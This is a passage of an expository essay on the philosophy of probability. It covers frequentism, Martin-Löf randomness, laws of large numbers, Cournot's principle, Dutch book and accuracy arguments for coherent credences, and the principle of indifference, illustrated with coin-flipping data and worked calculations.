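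The mathematical definition by weights becomes circular only when someone asks why these are the right weights. Multiplying the same two numbers for every toss makes sense if the tosses are independent and all have the same probabilities. Belonging to sets of tiny weight counts against a sequence only if weight measures improbability. Without these assumptions about probability, the weights of the shrinking bias would do just as well. So I think the circularity charge is correct against anyone who wants to explain what probability is, but not against anyone who only wants to use it.

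Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality*, make the best case for the second use. Suppose a physical law gives each measurement in an endless series a 1/2 probability of the result "up". The frequency of "up" then tends to 1/2 with probability 1, but this does not exclude a world in which every result is "up". If the law instead requires the results to be Martin-Löf random, it excludes that world and every other exception that an algorithm can describe. A probabilistic law then places an exact constraint on what happens. However, Barrett and colleagues take the probabilities from the physical theory, and they accept that limiting frequencies alone do not give a probability for a single measurement.

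### Back to finite records

Like a claim about limiting frequency, the claim that an infinite sequence is Martin-Löf random is compatible with any finite record. If the first million tosses of a random sequence are replaced with heads, the new sequence is still random, with a larger constant c. This is because adding the million original tosses to a program for any initial segment of the new sequence gives a program for the same segment of the old one, so the complexities differ by at most a fixed number of bits.

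Kolmogorov was more interested in finite strings, and complexity applies to them directly. But the complexity of a string depends on the machine that runs the programs. For any two universal machines, the complexities they give differ by at most a fixed constant, however long the string is, but for a particular string that constant can be larger than the complexity itself. Given any record of 1,000 tosses, we could build a machine that prints it from a one-bit program. Bienvenu and colleagues conclude that the complexity of a single string has no meaning, and that complexity is useful only for statements about strings as they get longer. This is a little harsh, because if we choose an ordinary programming language before the tosses, nobody can tailor it to the results. A 200-bit program in that language that printed all 1,000 results would then be strong evidence that something was wrong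 with the coin.

No algorithm can calculate complexity in general, whichever machine we choose. If one could, a short program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity of more than a million bits. But that program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the string's complexity would be less than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Compression software can show that a record has a short description, but if it fails to compress the record, a short description may still exist.

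In 1963, before publishing his definition of complexity, Kolmogorov proposed a finite version of von Mises's theory. He thought that limits did nothing to explain why probability theory works in practice, where the number of trials is always finite. In his version, a long finite record is random if the simplest selection rules hardly change its frequencies. This approach relies on there being few simple rules, whereas Wald had relied on being able to list the rules.

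For example, about 2 million rules can be written in 20 bits or fewer. Suppose each rule is applied to every possible record of 100,000 tosses, and a record fails a rule if the frequency of heads in the first 10,000 tosses the rule picks, if it picks that many, is outside the range from 0.47 to 0.53. By Hoeffding's inequality, at most about 3 in 100 million of the records fail any given rule. Even if no record failed more than one rule, at least 93% of the records would pass all of them.

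This is a proportion of strings, so we can find it by counting, without using limits or probabilities. It comes closer to what a frequentist needs than any of the definitions for infinite sequences. But someone still has to decide which rules are simple enough and how much variation to allow. And the count doesn't explain why a real coin should produce one of the strings in the 93%, unless we assume that all the strings are equally probable.

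## How many trials are enough?

In 1980 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen defined the probability of an event as the relative frequency it would have if someone ran a suitable experiment "often enough". Vervoort quotes this as a handy summary of the frequency view, but the definition gives no number of trials. Jacob Bernoulli gave the first numbers in *Ars Conjectandi*, published posthumously in 1713, which contains the earliest *law of large numbers*. The law now has two main versions. Suppose each toss of a coin lands heads with probability p, independently of the others, and let fₙ be the relative frequency of heads in the first n tosses.

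- Weak law: for every ε > 0, the probability that fₙ differs from p by more than ε tends to 0 as n grows.
- Strong law: with probability 1, fₙ tends to p.

The weak law deals with each number of tosses n separately. It makes a large gap between the frequency and the probability improbable at any given late toss, but it doesn't by itself rule out large gaps recurring forever. Suppose a lamp flashes on day n with probability 1/n, independently of other days. A flash on any particular late day is very improbable, yet with probability 1 the flashes never stop, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Under the strong law, large gaps eventually stop with probability 1. For a fair coin, this is Borel's 1909 result that the sequences whose frequency of heads does not tend to 1/2 have total length zero.

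The strong law of large numbers doesn't give a number of trials after which the observed frequency must stay close to the probability. *An effectivization of the law of large numbers for algorithmically random sequences* (Tadaki, 2022) comes as close to giving one as seems possible for a single sequence. If the sequence is Martin-Löf random for a computable probability p, then for all large enough n, the frequency is within 1/n of p after slightly more than n² terms. How large n must be depends on the sequence. If n = 100 is large enough, the frequency is within 0.01 of p after slightly more than 10,000 tosses.

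### From 25,550 tosses to 9,604

Bernoulli imagined drawing pebbles, with replacement, from an urn in which 3/5 of them are white. He calculated that 25,550 draws are enough to make the odds at least 1,000 to 1 that the frequency of white pebbles lies within 1/50 of 3/5. Raising the odds by another factor of ten takes only 5,708 more draws. His method greatly overestimates the number of draws needed. According to *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay* (2018), Pearson reworked it in 1925 and got almost the same result as the modern normal approximation, which gives about 6,500 draws.

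The answer still depends on the method. To have a 95% probability that the frequency of heads is within 0.01 of a fair coin's 1/2, the three usual calculations give:

| Method | What it relies on | Tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev's bound | any two tosses are independent | 50,000 |
| Hoeffding's bound | all the tosses are independent | 18,445 |
| Normal approximation | the approximate shape of the whole distribution | 9,604 |

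Chebyshev's bound, which Kolmogorov used to prove the weak law, limits the probability of a gap of at least ε between the frequency and 1/2 to 1/(4nε²). For a gap of 0.01 and 50,000 tosses, that limit is 5%. The bound uses only the average squared gap, which is 0.25/n, or 0.000005 for 50,000 tosses. If gaps of 0.01 or more had a probability above 5%, they alone would push the average above 0.05 × 0.01² = 0.000005. The bound therefore also covers a distribution in which the frequency is exactly right 95% of the time and wrong by exactly 0.01 the rest of the time. Independent tosses are not distributed that way, and the probability of so large a gap in 50,000 of them is about 8 in a million.

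Hoeffding's bound, 2e^(−2nε²), uses the independence of all the tosses. A large gap requires an excess of heads or tails across many independent tosses, and the probability of this shrinks exponentially as n grows. The normal approximation goes further and treats the possible frequencies as following a bell curve with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 0.5/√n. About 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre, and 1.96 × 0.5/√n equals 0.01 when n is 9,604.

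The last figure is the most accurate, but unlike the other two methods, the approximation can be too optimistic. *A frequentist interpretation of probability for model-based inductive inference* (Spanos, 2011) considers 100 tosses and a gap of at least 0.1. Hoeffding's bound on the probability of such a gap is 0.271. Spanos gives the actual probability as 0.0455, but that figure comes from the normal approximation. The exact probability is about 0.057.

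With any of the methods, reducing the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.001 requires a hundred times as many tosses, or about 960,000 by the normal approximation.

### 350,757 flips of real coins

*Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) tested a prediction from physics that required that kind of precision. In 2007 Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery had argued that people make a coin wobble slightly when they flip it, so it spends more of its flight with the starting side up and should land on that side about 51% of the time. Forty-eight people flipped 44 kinds of coin, usually on video, and caught them in the hand. They chose the starting side at random for the first flip in each sequence of about 100, and started each later flip from the side that had just come up.

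In 350,757 flips, the coins landed on the starting side 178,079 times, or 50.77%. They landed heads 175,421 times, or 50.01%. If the starting side made no difference, the expected number of same-side landings would be about 175,400, with a standard deviation of about 300. The actual count was nine standard deviations higher, and the probability of a count at least that high would be less than 1 in 10¹⁹.

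Much smaller experiments can easily miss such a bias. Suppose the true figure is 50.8%, and an experimenter announces a bias only if the frequency is so far from 0.5 that unbiased flips would give a result at least that extreme no more than 5% of the time. With 30,700 flips, the frequency has to be above about 0.5056 or below 0.4944. It will vary around 0.508 with a standard deviation of about 0.0029, so it will exceed 0.5056 about 80% of the time. With 10,000 flips, the experimenter would detect the bias only about 36% of the time. Before this study, Janet Larwood and Priscilla Ku had made 20,000 flips each. Larwood's coin landed on the starting side 10,231 times and Ku's 10,014 times, and a report on the experiment called the evidence ambiguous.

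These calculations treat the flips as *independent and identically distributed*, meaning that they do not influence one another and all have the same probabilities. But same-side rates in the study ranged from 48.7% to 60.1% across people. The bias also faded as people made more flips, perhaps because practice made their flips less wobbly. Bartoš and colleagues estimate that the same-side rate started at about 51.5% and that some 10,000 flips might be enough to nearly eliminate the bias. If so, more flips by the same 48 people could have moved the overall rate further from 50.8%.

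More flips by the same 48 people would not have removed the uncertainty about people in general either, because the same-side rate varies from person to person. The study puts the standard deviation of these rates at about 1.6 percentage points. With 48 people, that leaves the average uncertain by about 0.44 points in either direction, however often each person flips. When Bartoš and colleagues allowed for these differences, their 95% interval for the same-side probability became 0.505 to 0.515, nearly three times as wide as the interval from the simple calculation. They recommend that future studies use many people with a few thousand flips each.

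### Probably close, with what probability?

Every number of tosses given so far depends on a probability. For example, after 9,604 tosses of a fair coin, there is a 95% probability that the frequency of heads is within 0.01 of 1/2. A frequentist who wants to use this result to explain what probability is has to say what the 95% means, and the natural answer is another frequency. If many people each toss a fair coin 9,604 times, about 95% of them will get a frequency within 0.01 of 1/2.

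By the same normal approximation, it takes about 1,825 people, making 17.5 million tosses between them, to have a 95% probability that the proportion who succeed is within 0.01 of 0.95. Giving this second 95% a meaning in the same way would take 1,825 groups of 1,825 people and about 32 billion tosses, and there would then be a third 95% to explain.

The strong law replaces 95% with probability 1, but the regress is the same. A frequentist may say that a fair coin won't land heads forever because that has probability zero. As a statement about frequencies, this means that the proportion of all-heads runs tends to zero in an endless series of endless runs, but the run we are interested in could still be all heads.

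Kolmogorov wrote in 1933 that an event of probability zero is not necessarily impossible, and might even turn up in a long series of experiments. Vovk (2026), in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, points out that the second claim fits badly with Kolmogorov's own axioms. If we treat a fixed number of trials as one large experiment, the probability that the event turns up is at most 0 + 0 + … + 0. But this only shows that the event has probability zero in the series as well as in a single trial, and we still need a reason to expect that an event of probability zero won't happen.

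Dennis Lindley, a leading Bayesian, argued in 1965 that the frequentist definition of probability is circular. A large gap between the frequency and p is only unlikely, he wrote, and "unlikely" is itself a word about probability. Spanos replies by citing the mathematician Alfréd Rényi, who said there is no vicious circle because Bernoulli's law is a theorem deduced from the mathematical concept of probability. Rényi was right about the theorem, but Lindley objected to using it to define probability, which it cannot do because it is itself about probabilities.

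### Cournot's principle

One solution is to assume that a sufficiently improbable event will not happen. Bernoulli treated a very high probability as "moral certainty", meaning certainty for practical purposes. Shafer and Vovk (2003), in *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, credit Antoine-Augustin Cournot with the bolder claim, made in 1843, that probability theory has empirical meaning *only* because we rule out very improbable events. A heavy cone could in theory balance on its tip, but the probability is vanishingly small, so Cournot called this physically impossible. He said the same of a long series of trials in which the frequency differs substantially from the probability.

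*Cournot's principle*, in its usual modern form, is that we may expect an event specified in advance not to happen if its probability is very small. It lets us replace "the frequency will very probably be within 0.01 of 1/2" with "the frequency will be within 0.01 of 1/2". This ends the regress, because the prediction no longer involves probability.

Some statisticians preferred a weaker form, in which improbable events happen only rarely over many trials. This brings back the regress, because it implies only that frequencies are *usually* close to probabilities. Someone with one record of 10,000 tosses has to assume that this record is one of the usual ones.

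Kolmogorov adopted the strong form in 1933 as one of two principles that connect his axioms with experience. Under Principle A, we can be "practically certain" that the frequency of an event in a large number of trials will be close to its probability. Under Principle B, we can be practically certain that an event of very small probability won't happen in a single trial.

Principle A seems redundant. By the law of large numbers, a large gap after many tosses has a very small probability, so Principle B should already exclude it. Shafer and Vovk's *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2006) shows that this argument needs an extra assumption. Principle B is about a single trial, so we have to treat the whole series as one trial and multiply probabilities as if the tosses were independent. A model accurate enough for one toss may not be accurate enough for the whole series. The starting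 side makes almost no difference to ten flips, but a model that ignores it gives the count observed in 350,757 flips a probability of less than 1 in 10¹⁹. Vovk suggests that Kolmogorov kept Principle A mainly because it gives a way to measure a probability, and because he needed frequencies to motivate his axioms.

The obvious objection to Cournot's principle is that it is false, because improbable events happen all the time. The German textbook author Emanuel Czuber complained in 1903 that an event can still happen however small its probability. *Dynamics & Predictions in the Co-Event Interpretation* (2009) notes that each complete history of a long series of trials may be less probable than the events we want to rule out, so a literal reading of the principle would rule out every history.

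This is why the event has to be named in advance. Any sequence of 100 tosses has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, and nobody is surprised when one of them occurs. But if someone had written down that exact sequence beforehand, we would suspect a trick.

Even if we name improbable events in advance, one of them may well happen if we name enough of them. The probability of 20 heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin is slightly less than one in a million. But if a million people each toss a coin 20 times, the probability that at least one of them gets 20 heads is about 61%. Kolmogorov added that even when each of a very large number of predictions is practically certain, we can conclude nothing about whether they will all come true.

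So Cournot's principle works as a rule for using probabilities, provided we apply it sparingly and accept that it will sometimes mislead us, but it doesn't justify defining probability as frequency. Paul Lévy, who gave one of the clearest statements of the principle in the 1920s, compared probability to length and weight, which we measure by agreed methods and only approximately. On that view, a frequency is a measurement of a probability, and the two can differ. A fair coin can then land heads nine times in ten without contradiction, but the frequentist can no longer claim that probability is nothing more than frequency.

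Kolmogorov continued to call himself a frequentist, but he also moved in this direction. He saw no use for limits because real records are finite. According to *Kolmogorov's contributions to the foundations of probability* (Vovk and Shafer, 2003), Principle A has no essential role in the theory he developed from 1965 onwards. The theory keeps a version of Principle B, under which we expect that the outcome will not have a much shorter description than most of the other possible outcomes.

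### Betting against the model

Vovk and Shafer use large winnings, rather than small probabilities, as evidence against a probability model. In their game, before each toss of a coin, a forecaster announces a price for a ticket that pays £1 if the coin lands heads. A sceptic, who starts with £1 and may not go into debt, then buys or sells as many tickets as they like. If the sceptic becomes very rich, this discredits the forecaster's prices. Ville introduced this kind of betting strategy, but Vovk and Shafer use it to test a probability model against a finite record.

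The law of large numbers then becomes a statement about how much money the sceptic makes. Suppose the forecaster always charges 50p, as for a fair coin. The sceptic splits the £1 into two accounts of 50p, and on every toss stakes 2% of the first account on heads and 2% of the second on tails. If at least 51% of n tosses land heads, the first account grows by a factor of at least e^(0.0002n). After 18,445 tosses this factor is 40, so the account holds at least £20. If at least 51% land tails, the same is true of the second account. So after 18,445 tosses, either the frequency of heads is within 0.01 of 1/2 or the sceptic has turned the original £1 into at least £20.

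This is the same number that Hoeffding's bound gave for 95%, but here the conclusion is certain, because it follows from simple arithmetic and holds for every possible sequence of tosses.

We can play the same game with the flips that Bartoš and colleagues recorded. A sceptic who took the 51% predicted in 2007 seriously could have staked 2% of their capital on the starting side at every flip. With 178,079 wins and 172,678 losses at even odds, £1 would have become about £28 quadrillion. In their first analysis, Bartoš and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 176 quadrillion, about six times as large. This means the results are 176 quadrillion times more probable if there is a bias of about the predicted size than if there is none. A sceptic would also have ended up with £176 quadrillion by dividing the £1 among many strategies, each suited to a slightly different bias.

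Kolmogorov's principles apply to conditions that can be repeated without limit, but the game has the advantage of also applying to conditions that can't, such as the weather of 2026. A forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain on Monday and 20% on Tuesday has set a price for a bet on each day's rain, and a sceptic can bet against those prices even if no two days are alike. The sceptic's capital also measures how far the forecasts are discredited, so we don't need a sharp line between possible and impossible.

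The game still needs a principle like Cournot's. To conclude anything from the sceptic's £20, we have to assume that nobody should expect to multiply their money by 20 against correct prices. This is close to Cournot's principle in another form, because a fair bet on an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 multiplies the bettor's money by 1,000 if the event happens. The sceptic also has to choose the strategy in advance, since there is always some strategy that would have won. The game shows how frequencies can count against the forecaster's prices, which are not themselves frequencies, but it leaves open whether those prices describe the world or the forecaster's opinion.

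### Typical data

Spanos defends a frequentist interpretation that uses the strong law to link probability to data. A statistician begins with a statistical model, such as independent tosses with a constant probability θ of heads. In this model, the probability of heads is the number to which the relative frequency of heads converges with probability 1. The "long run" means that the process described by the model is repeatable in principle, not that someone must keep tossing a physical coin until it wears out. A computer can simulate thousands of repetitions in moments. A single toss also has a probability, because the model assigns it one.

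To connect the model with an actual record, the statistician also treats the record as a "truly typical" product of the process, and checks this by testing the model's assumptions. Suppose 20 tosses alternate between heads and tails. The frequency of heads is 1/2, but the tosses hardly look independent. A runs test detects this by counting unbroken runs of the same result. Here there are 20 runs, and only 2 of the 184,756 arrangements of ten heads and ten tails have that many.

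The coin-flipping study shows why Spanos's emphasis on testing is valuable. A statistician who assumed independent flips with one constant probability would report 0.508 with great confidence. Testing that assumption would reveal the differences between people and the effect of practice, and lead to a model in which the probability changes over time. Spanos explicitly allows such models, so his frequentism is not limited to identical trials. He gives no universal answer to how many trials are enough. The strong law shows only that learning is possible in the long run, so for a particular record the statistician has to calculate the probability of error from the full model.

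The regress remains, though, in the word "typical". Spanos argues that the strong law involves only the mathematical notion of a set of measure zero, so it has no hidden reference to frequencies. That is correct, but the atypical records of 20 tosses don't have measure zero. Independent tosses can produce the perfectly alternating record, and we reject it because only about 1 in 92,000 of the arrangements is so regular. To conclude from this that the record did not come from independent tosses, we have to apply Cournot's principle. Spanos presents the strong law as the foundation, but he needs Cournot's principle as much as Kolmogorov did.

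### How small is small enough?

Bernoulli wanted magistrates to set definite limits for moral certainty, in a passage quoted by *The History of Moral Certainty as the Pre-History of Typicality* (2023), and suggested 0.99 or 0.999 as examples. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed 9,999 in 10,000. In 1939 Borel gave three limits below which a probability is negligible: 10⁻⁶ on the human scale, 10⁻¹⁵ on the scale of the Earth and 10⁻⁵⁰ on that of the cosmos. The example of the million people with their coins shows why one limit may not work for every scale, since an event that one person can safely ignore may be likely to happen to someone in a large group.

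The choice makes less difference to the number of trials than one might expect. By the normal approximation, these are the numbers of tosses after which a gap of more than 0.01 between the frequency of heads and a fair coin's 1/2 becomes negligible:

| Limit | Negligible probability | Tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli, 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 16,600 |
| Bernoulli, 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 | 27,100 |
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | 37,800 |
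| Borel, human scale | 10⁻⁶ | 59,800 |
| Borel, Earth | 10⁻¹⁵ | 161,000 |
| Borel, cosmos | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 561,000 |

Bernoulli's most lenient limit and Borel's strictest differ by a factor of 10⁴⁸, but meeting Borel's takes only about 34 times as many tosses, so someone who can run enough trials can satisfy nearly everybody.

The choice of limit can change the verdict on an existing record. If the starting side makes no difference, the probability of a result at least as lopsided as Larwood's 10,231 out of 20,000 is about 1 in 900. A magistrate who required 0.99 would find that her flips were biased, and one who required 0.999 would not, even if they agreed about the flips, the model and the calculation. *External observer reflections on QBism* (2015) describes the choice of a limit as a subjective element in Kolmogorov's account, though the people who used the principle treated probability as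 objective. The magistrates can give reasons for their limits, such as the harm a wrong verdict would do, but those reasons concern the stakes, not how often the coin lands on its starting side.

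## Why should degrees of belief obey the rules of probability?

Relative frequencies in a finite group automatically obey the axioms of probability, but a person's credences may not. Pettigrew (2020), in *Dutch Book Arguments*, gives the example of believing more strongly that a person is over six feet tall than that the same person is over five feet tall. Everyone over six feet is also over five feet, so these credences break the rules, but people can still have them. Subjectivists have to explain what is wrong with such credences and how to put a number on a belief.

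### Prices and preferences

De Finetti's 1937 answer used betting prices to measure degrees of belief. Suppose a bet pays £1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. If a person would be willing either to buy or to sell the bet for 60p, their degree of belief in rain is 0.6. Someone who might have to take either side has a reason to name a fair price, since a high price would hurt them as a buyer and a low one would hurt them as a seller.

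Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, had already discussed betting in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He thought the method "fundamentally sound", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, but he saw that prices reflect more than belief. A person who is sure that a coin is fair may still refuse to pay £400,000 for an even chance of £1 million, because losing their house would hurt more than the million would help. De Finetti recommended small stakes, but Ramsey had pointed out that people may not care about small sums. A bet can also affect the event, as when someone stakes a fortune on sleeping well and then lies awake. In other cases, the event affects the value of the prize. At the time of the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain bet on the end of the world and stood to win a million pounds, which he could not have spent if the world had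 ended.

Ramsey's own method starts from a person's preferences among prizes of any sort. It derives both credences and *utilities*, which are numbers for how much the person values each prize:

1. Find a statement in which the person has a credence of 1/2. It has to be one whose truth they don't care about for its own sake, such as the result of a coin toss. Suppose they prefer a bicycle to a pencil, but don't mind whether heads brings the bicycle and tails the pencil or the other way round. Then their credence in heads is 1/2.
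2. Use the coin to measure utilities. Let the bicycle have a utility of 1 and the pencil 0. If the person likes a concert ticket exactly as much as a toss for the bicycle or the pencil, the ticket has a utility of 1/2. If they like a book exactly as much as a toss for the ticket or the pencil, the book has a utility of 1/4.
3. Use the utilities to measure other credences. Suppose the person likes the book exactly as much as a promise of the bicycle if a certain horse wins and the pencil if it loses. Then their credence that the horse will win is 1/4.

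In general, if a person is indifferent between A for certain and a gamble that gives B if X is true and C if X is false, their credence in X is

(u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C)),

where u stands for utility. Ramsey showed that credences measured in this way obey the axioms for finite collections of events, provided the person's preferences are consistent and cover enough options.

In 1954 L. J. Savage developed this into a theory in which a person's preferences determine a single set of coherent credences. Sosa and colleagues set out a later system of the same kind. One of its axioms is that preferences are transitive, so anyone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C. Another implies that a person who would rather win £10 if it rains than if it snows would also rather win a car if it rains than if it snows.

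Few people have preferences this orderly. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey replaced his earlier psychological reading of the theory and treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. Expected utility is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The derivation from preferences shows only that we *can* describe a consistent person as having coherent credences. We could instead replace each credence with its square and suppose that the person weighs outcomes by the square roots of the new credences. Credences of 1/2 in rain and 1/2 in no rain then become 1/4 and 1/4, which don't add up to 1, but the person makes the same choices. Hájek and others have asked why the first description should count as the correct one.

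### A sure loss

Ramsey also mentioned a more direct argument in passing, and de Finetti made much more of it. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.6 in rain tomorrow and a credence of 0.6 in no rain. They will pay 60p for a £1 bet on each, which comes to £1.20, but only one of the bets can win:

| Weather | Bet on rain | Bet on no rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | +40p | −60p | −20p |
| No rain | −60p | +40p | −20p |

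This is a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that are each acceptable by a person's own credences but together guarantee that person a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a recipe for constructing one against anyone who violates an axiom. If someone's credences in rain and no rain are only 0.4 each, a bookmaker can buy a £1 bet on each from them for 80p in total and collect £1 whether or not it rains.

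The credences about height also lead to a guaranteed loss. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 that a stranger is over six feet tall and 0.4 that the stranger is over five feet. They buy a £1 bet on the first for 50p and sell a £1 bet on the second for 40p, so they start 10p down. If the stranger is over six feet, they win £1 and pay £1. If the stranger is under five feet, neither bet pays out. Either way, they lose 10p. If the stranger's height is in between, they pay £1 and win nothing, so they lose £1.10.

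Coherent people are safe from such bets. Kemeny and Lehman independently proved this converse theorem in 1955. If we average a bet's gains and losses over the possible outcomes, weighting each outcome by the person's credence in it, the average is zero at the person's own price. With a credence of 0.6 in rain, for example, it is 0.6 × 40p − 0.4 × 60p = 0. If the credences are coherent, the average for several bets together is the sum of the separate averages, which is also zero. Bets that lost money in every outcome would have a negative average, so a coherent person's prices can't allow them.

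This proof covers only a finite number of bets. Suppose someone is certain that one of the whole numbers will win an infinite lottery, but has a credence of 0 in each number winning. These credences violate countable additivity, because they add up to 0 rather than 1. For every number, this person will give away a bet that pays £1 if that number wins, so they will certainly lose £1. De Finetti rejected countable additivity, so he could not treat a sure loss from infinitely many bets as proof of irrationality.

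### The same bets in reverse

In 2008 Hájek pointed out that sure gains would support an equally good argument that people ought to be incoherent. The person with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 is equally willing to *sell* both bets. They would then receive £1.20, pay out £1 and make 20p whatever the weather. Swapping the two sides turns any Dutch book into a sure gain, or "Czech book". Coherent people can't get a sure gain at exactly their own prices, for the same reason that they can't suffer a sure loss.

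Hájek's repair is to assume that people also accept bets at prices better than their own. A coherent person with credences of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain will then buy both bets at 45p each, and make 10p for certain. So coherent people can make sure gains too, but only incoherent people will accept a set of fair or favourable bets that is bound to lose. The converse theorem still holds, because if every bet has an average gain of zero or more by the person's own credences, so does the whole set.

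Even so, a person can refuse to bet, or never meet a clever bookmaker. Many defenders of the argument therefore treat the Dutch book as a sign of inconsistency rather than a practical risk of losing money. Selling a £1 bet on rain for 60p has the same results as buying a £1 bet on no rain for 40p, since both gain the person 60p if it stays dry and lose them 40p if it rains. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in both rain and no rain thinks 60p is a fair price for the sale, which amounts to valuing the bet on no rain at 40p, but they would also pay 60p for that bet. Ramsey thought it absurd for a choice to depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered".

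This is a better argument, but it relies heavily on each bet having a single fair price. Brian Hedden noted in 2013 that anyone who regards 60p as fair for both buying and selling the bet on rain is already committed to 40p for the bet on no rain, so the premise contains part of the conclusion. Many people have no such price. In Walley's theory, someone may be willing to buy either bet for up to 33p but not to sell it for less than 67p. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit from this person, and nothing in the argument forces them to settle on one number. Savage-style theories avoid this problem only by assumption. One axiom in Sosa and colleagues' system is that every event is exactly as likely as some standard event, such as drawing one of 37 marked tickets from 100.

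The argument also assumes that a person who accepts each of two bets will accept both together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with four dollars who needs two for the bus. They might risk two dollars on either bet alone but not on both, because if they lost both they would have to walk home. Using utilities instead of dollars helps only if the utility of the two bets together equals the sum of their separate utilities.

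Coherence can also conflict with good sense in mathematics. A subjectivist who hasn't looked up a certain digit of π would naturally have a credence of 1/10 that it is a 7. But that claim is necessarily true or necessarily false. If the axioms require credence 1 in every necessary truth, a credence of 1/10 is incoherent, and anyone who knows the digit can make a sure profit by betting with the subjectivist at the matching odds. A weaker version of the axioms, which requires full credence only in the truths of elementary logic, permits a credence of 1/10, but people who follow it can still face some sure losses.

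### The argument from accuracy

Other philosophers have tried to justify the rules without appealing to bets. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce argued that incoherent credences are less accurate than they need to be. The ideal credence is 1 in a true statement and 0 in a false one. A popular way to measure inaccuracy is to square each credence's distance from the ideal and add up the results over all the statements.

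If it rains, credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain have an inaccuracy of (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52. The inaccuracy is the same if it stays dry. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have an inaccuracy of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, so they are more accurate in both cases.

A person's credences in rain and no rain can be plotted as a point on a graph. The ideal point is (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it doesn't, and the coherent credences form the straight line between these two points. The point (0.6, 0.6) lies off this line. Moving it to the nearest point on the line, (0.5, 0.5), brings it closer to the ideal point whether or not it rains.

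The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) states the general theorem in two parts: every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every possible case, and no coherent set has an alternative that is at least as accurate in every case and more accurate in some. The second part is the converse that Hájek's criticism requires, because without it coherent credences might have the same defect and there would be no reason to prefer them.

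The result depends on how one measures inaccuracy. With plain distances instead of squared ones, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 score 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, and credences of 0.5 and 0.5 also score 1, so the coherent person has no advantage. Defenders of the argument reject plain distance because it encourages exaggeration. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain would expect an average error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 from that credence, but only 0.3 from a credence of 1. Under squared distance, someone with coherent credences expects them to be more accurate than any others. Joyce argued in 2009 that any acceptable measure must have this property, since any coherent set of credences could be the only rational response to some body of evidence. This is a good reason to dislike plain distance, but it gives coherent credences a special status before the argument has shown that they deserve one.

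Accuracy can also conflict with evidence. Suppose someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. The coherent alternatives that are more accurate however the coin lands all have a credence in heads between about 0.53 and 0.57, but the person knows the chance is 0.7. The sensible correction is 0.7 and 0.3, but this is less accurate than the original if the coin lands tails (a total squared error of 0.98 against 0.65). A defender can answer that the theorem only shows that 0.7 and 0.6 are defective, and that the person should use the evidence to choose the replacement.

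The argument goes wrong when having a credence changes the facts, as in the bet on a good night's sleep. For example, a mind-reader might control whether a statement is true. If a person has credences of exactly 0.8 in the statement and 0.1 in its negation, the mind-reader makes it true. Otherwise, the mind-reader makes it false if the person's credence in it is above 0.5, and true if that credence is 0.5 or lower. The incoherent pair scores 0.05, and no coherent pair can score below 0.5. Joyce and Pettigrew accept that credences need not be coherent in such cases.

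### Coherent and absurd

Even if these arguments were perfect, they would not answer the hardest objection to de Finetti's subjectivism, which is that coherence only limits how a person's credences fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who is certain that the sentence describing their opinion rules the universe. This person can be coherent, and conditionalizing on evidence will never change their mind, because a credence of 1 stays at 1.

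Some subjectivists add the rule that every possibility must have a credence above 0. This rule forbids certainty, but it also forbids a credence of 0 in the ruling sentence while allowing one of 0.999, which seems the wrong way round. This problem arises because coherence is like consistency among ordinary beliefs, and a consistent set of beliefs can be entirely false. Ordinary beliefs can also be judged by whether they are true, but de Finetti offered no similar standard for credences.

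Ramsey suggested a standard for judging habits of belief. He thought that if a person habitually expects yellow toadstools to be unwholesome, the best credence for them to have is generally the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. But this gives the subjectivist a reference class problem. Suppose 80% of yellow toadstools are unwholesome, but only 30% of those that grow under birches are. Someone looking at a yellow toadstool under a birch has to decide whether to judge their habit of belief about all yellow toadstools or only about those under birches.

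### Sharing credence equally

Objective Bayesians want rules that determine the prior. The oldest rule is to spread credence evenly over the possibilities. John Maynard Keynes named it the *principle of indifference*, though he criticized it. It works well for a prize behind one of three doors, where it gives each door a probability of one third.

Jaynes's *principle of maximum entropy* extends the principle of indifference to cases where we have some information. The entropy of a set of probabilities is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is larger when the probabilities are more evenly spread. We choose the probabilities with the highest entropy that fit what we know. With no information about a die, that means 1/6 for each face. If we know only that its long-run average score is 4.5 instead of a fair die's 3.5, the probabilities from one to six become about 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.17, 0.24 and 0.35.

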